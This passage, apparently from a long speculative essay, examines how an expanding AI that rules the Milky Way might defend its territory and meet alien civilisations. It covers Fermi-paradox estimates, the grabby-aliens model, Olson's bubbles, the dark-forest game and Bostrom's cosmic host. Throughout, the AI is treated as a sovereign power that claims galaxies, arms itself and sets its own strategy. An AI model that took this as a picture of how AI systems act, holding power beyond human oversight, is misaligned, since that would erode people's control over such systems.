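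Backup settlements in the Solar System would be much less safe from an enemy at a neighbouring star than from one in another galaxy. The energy needed to sweep the area where a moving habitat might be grows with the square of the distance, so it is 625 million times smaller at 100 light years than at 2.5 million. But even a close enemy would be working from old information. Korhonen calculates that an attacking force sent from 200 light years away would arrive at least 400 years after the light that prompted the attack had left its target. By then a planet-bound civilisation might have spread into space and learned to retaliate.

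### A patchwork of galaxies

If defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, each galaxy stays with whoever settles it first, and different powers own different galaxies. Wiblin notes that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours. How much territory a power held in the long run would depend on how much it settled before others did. Once it had secured its galaxy, it could safely pursue goals it had put off.

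Some competition would remain. Powers might also trade, mainly in knowledge or promises about how to use their own resources, because shipping goods between galaxies would rarely be worth the energy. For example, a civilisation that disliked how its neighbour treated conscious beings could offer to make some paperclips, if the neighbour valued them, in return for an end to that treatment. An array of telescopes about a hundred times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance could make out kilometre-wide objects in Andromeda, so each side could check part of what the other did, with a delay of 2.5 million years.

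Civilisations could also try to change one another's goals. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he expects expanding civilisations to compete for influence over the culture of the next hundred billion years. He doubts that technologically mature ones would fall for malicious messages. An honest argument might be harder to resist, and if it persuaded a galaxy's rulers, its sender would gain an ally without fighting. Cautious rulers might refuse to read their neighbours' messages, but they would give up whatever they could have learned from them.

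Threats would work best against civilisations that stayed close to their stars, since a laser can burn a fixed target without the attacker sending any matter. A demand and its reply would take five million years. Carrying out the threat would also bring the attacker no territory, so the victim might not believe it. The risk of attack could still push every civilisation towards scattered, mobile habitats. Competition would then still affect how civilisations live, even if it no longer affected what they want.

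Distance may also protect the Milky Way and Andromeda from each other only temporarily, because the two galaxies eventually merge in Nagamine and Loeb's simulation. As they approached, each side would have less warning of an attack and could aim more accurately, so the galaxies' owners would have good reason to agree on a border before that happened.

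## Alien civilisations as competitors

The rival galaxies of the previous section could both have been settled from Earth, or one could belong to aliens. By Bostrom's definition, an AI that ruled the whole Milky Way would not be a singleton if an alien power was close enough to threaten it. Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years, a tiny fraction of its age, so even one earlier civilisation that kept spreading should have reached us by now.

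### Why an empty galaxy is unsurprising

People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven quantities, such as the rate of star formation, the share of habitable planets on which life begins and the average lifetime of a civilisation. Multiplying best guesses for these quantities often gives hundreds or thousands of civilisations in our galaxy. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating these guesses as certain.

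"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the effect of uncertainty with nine made-up factors, which are multiplied together to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 because a few draws give very large numbers, but many draws give an expected number of civilisations below one.

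Our actual uncertainty is much greater, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent the rate at which life begins by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. In their model, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

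Accounting for what astronomers have failed to find raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. Failed radio searches barely change the odds because they have covered so few stars, but the absence of alien settlers changes them a lot.

The range of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and another expert might choose a narrower one. But even with the most optimistic published guess for every other factor, the chance of an empty galaxy is 41%.

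### The grabby-aliens model

Aliens could also be common on a larger scale but too far away to have reached us. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a grabby civilisation as one that expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No new grabby civilisation can start in space that one already controls.

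The argument begins with "hard steps", developments such as the origin of life that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet produces it within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth does is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times as long, so we would expect most advanced life to appear far in the future, which makes humanity look surprisingly early.

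Grabby civilisations would explain this by setting a deadline. If they soon fill the universe, nobody can arise in empty space later on, and our date is no longer unusual. The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | What Hanson and colleagues fit it to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | The timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate of appearance | Our own date, treated as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation | Roughly one per million galaxies |
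| Expansion speed | The absence of alien regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

The number of hard steps can be estimated because, on a planet that completes them all in time, the gaps between steps and the time left over at the end have the same average length, however difficult each step is. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. About five intervals of that length fit into the total, and since the last is the time left over, this suggests four hard steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, and using that as the interval instead suggests 12 or 13.

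The estimate of grabby aliens' speed relies on a selection effect. If a civilisation expands at a fraction s of the speed of light, it would already have reached us from s³ of the places and times at which it could have started and be visible to us today. At half the speed of light, that share is an eighth, so we would be much more likely to see aliens coming than to find them already here. At 90%, it is 73%, so in most cases where we could have seen them, they would already have arrived and we would not be here to look. The fact that we see no grabby aliens therefore suggests that they are either fast or absent.

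If alien civilisations expanded slowly, we would probably see them. In a version of the model with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, three quarters of new civilisations would see at least one alien region that appeared more than 15 times as wide as the full Moon.

### When and where the AI would meet them

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They estimate that a cube 3.3 billion light years across contains about 70 million galaxies. At that density, neighbouring civilisations would start roughly 800 million light years apart if each held a million galaxies. The distance would be about 370 million light years at the low end of their range and 2.5 billion at the high end.

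If our descendants expanded too, they would meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. But in the version with six hard steps, 1% of civilisations meet a neighbour within 19 million years.

An equal inside our own galaxy is much less likely. We could expect even one other civilisation of any kind in the Milky Way's entire history only if more than 10,000 civilisations stayed quiet for each one that became grabby. The ratio would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one that is active now, if quiet civilisations last a million years on average.

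The aliens would probably have equally advanced technology, since both sides would have had hundreds of millions of years to discover whatever there is to discover, but one side might have more territory. Suppose two powers start 800 million light years apart and expand at 80% of light speed, but one starts 200 million years before the other. When they meet, the older one has travelled 480 million light years and the younger one 320 million. If each has expanded about as far in every other direction, the older power has more than three times as much territory.

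### Objections to the model

Evolution may have involved fewer hard steps than estimated, because it might have spent most of its time waiting for the right conditions. If complex life had to wait 3.2 billion years for enough oxygen, only 2.2 billion years of the Earth's habitable period were left for hard steps. With 1.1 billion habitable years remaining today, the estimate would then fall from four hard steps to one. Hanson and colleagues allow for such delays, but with so few steps humanity may not be early.

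Planets around small, long-lived stars may also be unsuitable for life. They can stay warm only by orbiting very close to their star, where flares might strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues reply that with six hard steps humanity would be among the earliest 11% even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. But being that early is only a mild coincidence, and hardly needs aliens to explain it.

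Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* raises a deeper objection about how to reason from our own existence. One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, so the answer depends on the group. Hanson and colleagues in effect compare us with observers on planets that stay habitable about as long as the Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps, but with all advanced civilisations when they argue that we are early.

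The argument would be weaker if it compared us throughout with either civilisations on planets like the Earth or all civilisations. In the first group we are not especially early, because star formation is declining and most such planets will have had their chance to produce a civilisation within 50 billion years. In the second group, the fact that we live on a short-lived planet is evidence that either hard steps are few or long-lived planets are rarely habitable. When the Center on Long-Term Risk applied the self-sampling assumption to all civilisations at our stage, it concluded with about 85% confidence that we are alone in the observable universe. That figure falls to about 59% for someone who is sure that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years.

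The self-indication assumption leads to the opposite conclusion. Under this assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours theories in which more observers like us exist. Using it, the Center on Long-Term Risk put the chance that we are alone below 0.1%.

### Finnveden's estimate

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, used the self-indication assumption to work out how much space aliens would leave us. The paper begins with three theories of how often civilisations appear among the 10²² stars in the observable universe: once in every 10¹⁰ stars, once in every 10²⁰ or once in every 10³⁰. The first theory implies a trillion civilisations, at least one of which would almost certainly have reached us. The second implies about a hundred, few enough that we could have missed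 them. It also implies ten billion times as many civilisations like ours as the third, so the self-indication assumption favours it over the third by that factor.

Together, the two pressures favour a narrow range in which aliens are about as common as they can be without having reached us. In Finnveden's simulation, where probes travel at 80% of light speed, other civilisations have on average taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time Earth's probes arrive. Without Earth's expansion, they would eventually have reached about two thirds of the remaining 5% as well.

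These figures are based on the assumption that at least one civilisation in 10,000 goes on to settle other galaxies. Finnveden left out futures in which almost none do, because they offer little chance to influence the long term. That is reasonable when deciding where to direct one's efforts, but the self-indication assumption gives heavy weight to those futures, since many civilisations like ours can coexist if none of them expands. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to the probability that an AI from Earth will meet aliens.

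| Estimate | What it infers from our existence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | Nothing special | 39–85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
| Hanson and colleagues | Our date is typical | Aliens hold 40–50% of the universe now |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, self-sampling | We are typical of civilisations at our stage | About 85% chance that we are alone |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, self-indication | Observers like us are common | Less than 0.1% chance that we are alone |
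| Finnveden, self-indication | Observers like us are common | Aliens reach 95% of our reachable space first |

Philosophers disagree about whether the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption is right, and more telescope data may not settle the question. Anyone who gives both assumptions substantial weight should take the possibility of alien rivals seriously without being confident that they exist.

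### Olson's expanding bubbles

The physicist S. Jay Olson had modelled expanding civilisations before Hanson and colleagues did. As *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) sets it out, Olson's formula for the share of space that is still empty at time t is:

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

Here f(t′) is the rate per unit volume at which expanding civilisations appear at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilisation appearing at t′ has reached by time t. The integral is the average number of civilisations that would have reached a given point by time t if none blocked another's expansion.

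They have filled about 10% of space if that average is 0.1, 63% if it is 1, and more than 99.99% if it is 10. A hundredfold rise in the rate of appearance therefore takes the universe from nearly empty to nearly full. Our uncertainty about the rate covers dozens of orders of magnitude, so a half-full universe would be a strange coincidence unless something about our own position selects for it. Hanson et al. and Finnveden both describe such a selection effect.

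Olson bases the rate at which expanding civilisations appear on models of how stars and planets form, whereas Hanson and colleagues use a simple power of time. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Olson's model puts the nearest expanding civilisations about a billion light years away, close to the spacing in the grabby-aliens model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models assume that humanity appeared at a typical time and infer a high expansion speed from the fact that we see no other civilisations.

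Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, also found that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if they have filled a substantial part of the universe. Early disasters could make aliens easier to see. In the model in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (Olson, 2017), explosions that sterilise whole galaxies delay the first civilisations, leaving more room for later ones to appear at about our own time. But the models cannot show that aliens exist, and *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) states that its results also fit a universe with no expanding civilisations.

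### Machines that stay at home

Even if many civilisations build advanced AI, the AI might not spread. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argued in *Scientific American* in 2024 that most aliens may be machines, and that these machines need not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection would not have shaped them. The sky could then look empty even if machine intelligence were common.

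This could be true of most machines and still not explain why the sky looks empty. If a thousand AIs arose near enough to have reached us, and each had a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that none would expand is only about 0.004%. Hanson and colleagues make the related point about their own model that, even if very few civilisations ever expand for long, those few would have a hugely disproportionate effect on the universe. If one AI in a thousand takes a million galaxies and each of the others keeps a single star, that one AI holds nearly all the settled territory.

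Machines can also meet Lewontin's requirements for natural selection, though an AI that stayed in one place could suppress selection more easily than one with colonies it could not supervise. So Rees and Livio's argument is most convincing for an AI that never sends out colonies. An expanding AI from Earth would be unlikely to face serious competition from an AI of that kind.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expanding civilisations visibly change their surroundings. Astronomers have surveyed about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation uses more than 85% of the starlight, but such a survey could miss a network of small, efficient machines. Hanson and colleagues accept that subtle changes would undermine their estimate of how fast aliens expand. Aliens could then be expanding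 more slowly, and astronomers might find the faint circular borders of their territory. Searching the Moon for alien artefacts could also test the idea.

### Preparing for aliens before contact

An AI that expected to meet aliens might change its behaviour long before meeting them. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) gives two reasons to fear an alien AI. One is the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that civilisations stay silent because none can be sure of another's intentions or of how fast its technology will advance. Naudé models this as a game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal, and an alien civilisation that hears it can reply, stay silent or strike. The best strategies are for Earth to stay silent and for the aliens to strike if they hear anything.

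The game leads to this result because, under its payoffs, contact benefits neither side and a strike removes a possible threat at no loss to the attacker. A strike against an AI with billions of scattered habitats would take a lot of resources and would probably leave survivors. The advice to hide is also useless to a civilisation that visibly rebuilds every galaxy it reaches.

Naudé's other reason is that civilisations compete for finite resources. He quotes Miller and Felton, who argue that even a peaceful species should settle its neighbourhood in self-defence, because a hostile one might otherwise do so. If they are right, even an AI that did not care about territory would expand.

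Such an AI would still have little reason to hurry. Suppose it and an alien power start expanding at the same time, 800 million light years apart, at 80% of light speed. If we ignore cosmic expansion, they meet halfway after 500 million years. Each year the AI delays moves the border 0.4 light years closer to its home. With similar neighbours on every side, the AI would lose about three millionths of its territory by waiting 1,000 years.

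An AI that delays its expansion by a million years loses about 0.3% of what it could otherwise claim, some 15 times the loss that Ord attributed to cosmic expansion alone. The delay would still be worthwhile if the AI used it to make its probes more than 0.2% faster. Starting a few decades earlier makes no practical difference on this timescale, although Naudé recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution. In a scenario that the Center on Long-Term Risk found especially likely under the self-indication assumption, the chance that light from an expanding civilisation reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million.

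The AI could also postpone most of its military spending. In the same example, its frontier colonies would be about 356 million light years from home when they first saw the aliens' home region, about 56 million years before the two frontiers met. If both sides expanded at 99% of light speed, the colonies would still have about two million years to prepare. A colony could build a great deal in that time, provided it had kept the necessary knowledge and industry. But it would be so far from home that it would have to decide how to treat the aliens without asking the ruler.

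The AI's original design may therefore need to include decisions about conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that people could reduce the risk of a distant war by influencing the values and commitments that early AI systems lock in. This would work only if those commitments survived hundreds of millions of years of redesign and colonisation.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Besides expanding or arming itself, the AI could try to behave in ways that others would accept. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whichever beings' preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be civilisations that control whole galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He argues that if these beings share norms, we have reason to build an AI that respects those norms and becomes a "good cosmic citizen".

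Some of the reasons are practical, since a powerful neighbour may reward cooperation and punish aggression. Others are moral. Bostrom compares us to a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. Being strong enough to keep it shut doesn't make it right for the traveller to do so. A good citizen could still use some resources for its own purposes but would not insist on its own idea of a fair share.

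Bostrom thinks the host could influence an AI it can never reach. Suppose an AI wants paperclips to exist everywhere, and a civilisation beyond its reach wants conscious beings everywhere to live well. The civilisation could make some paperclips if it predicts that such an AI would treat conscious beings well. If the AI worked this out, it would have a reason to treat them well, even though neither side ever receives a message from the other.

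This requires each side to predict the other accurately from first principles. The AI must also guess which of countless possible civilisations to please, and some may want opposite things. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might converge on similar values or find ways to coordinate, but he also allows that members of the cosmic host may be in conflict. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether different minds would come to think alike.

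Bostrom's confidence that a host exists also depends on how broadly he defines it. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may live in a simulation. But he considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains other civilisations, and only civilisations there could ever take territory from an AI. The practical case for obeying those civilisations' norms is therefore much weaker than the case that a host exists somewhere.

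Suppose a norm required the AI to give up 1% of its resources, perhaps by leaving some inhabited planets alone. If the AI saw a 15% chance of meeting aliens, the norm would be worth obeying only if it raised the AI's chance of keeping the rest in such a meeting by about seven percentage points. A norm that required little sacrifice, such as a rule against unprovoked attacks, might well be worth obeying, but one that required giving up half the AI's galaxies would not.

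If the AI planned to ignore such norms until it saw someone who could enforce them, light from its earlier behaviour would already be on its way. In the example with frontiers moving at 80% of light speed, the aliens at the border would by then have been able to see the first 100 million years of the AI's rule at home.
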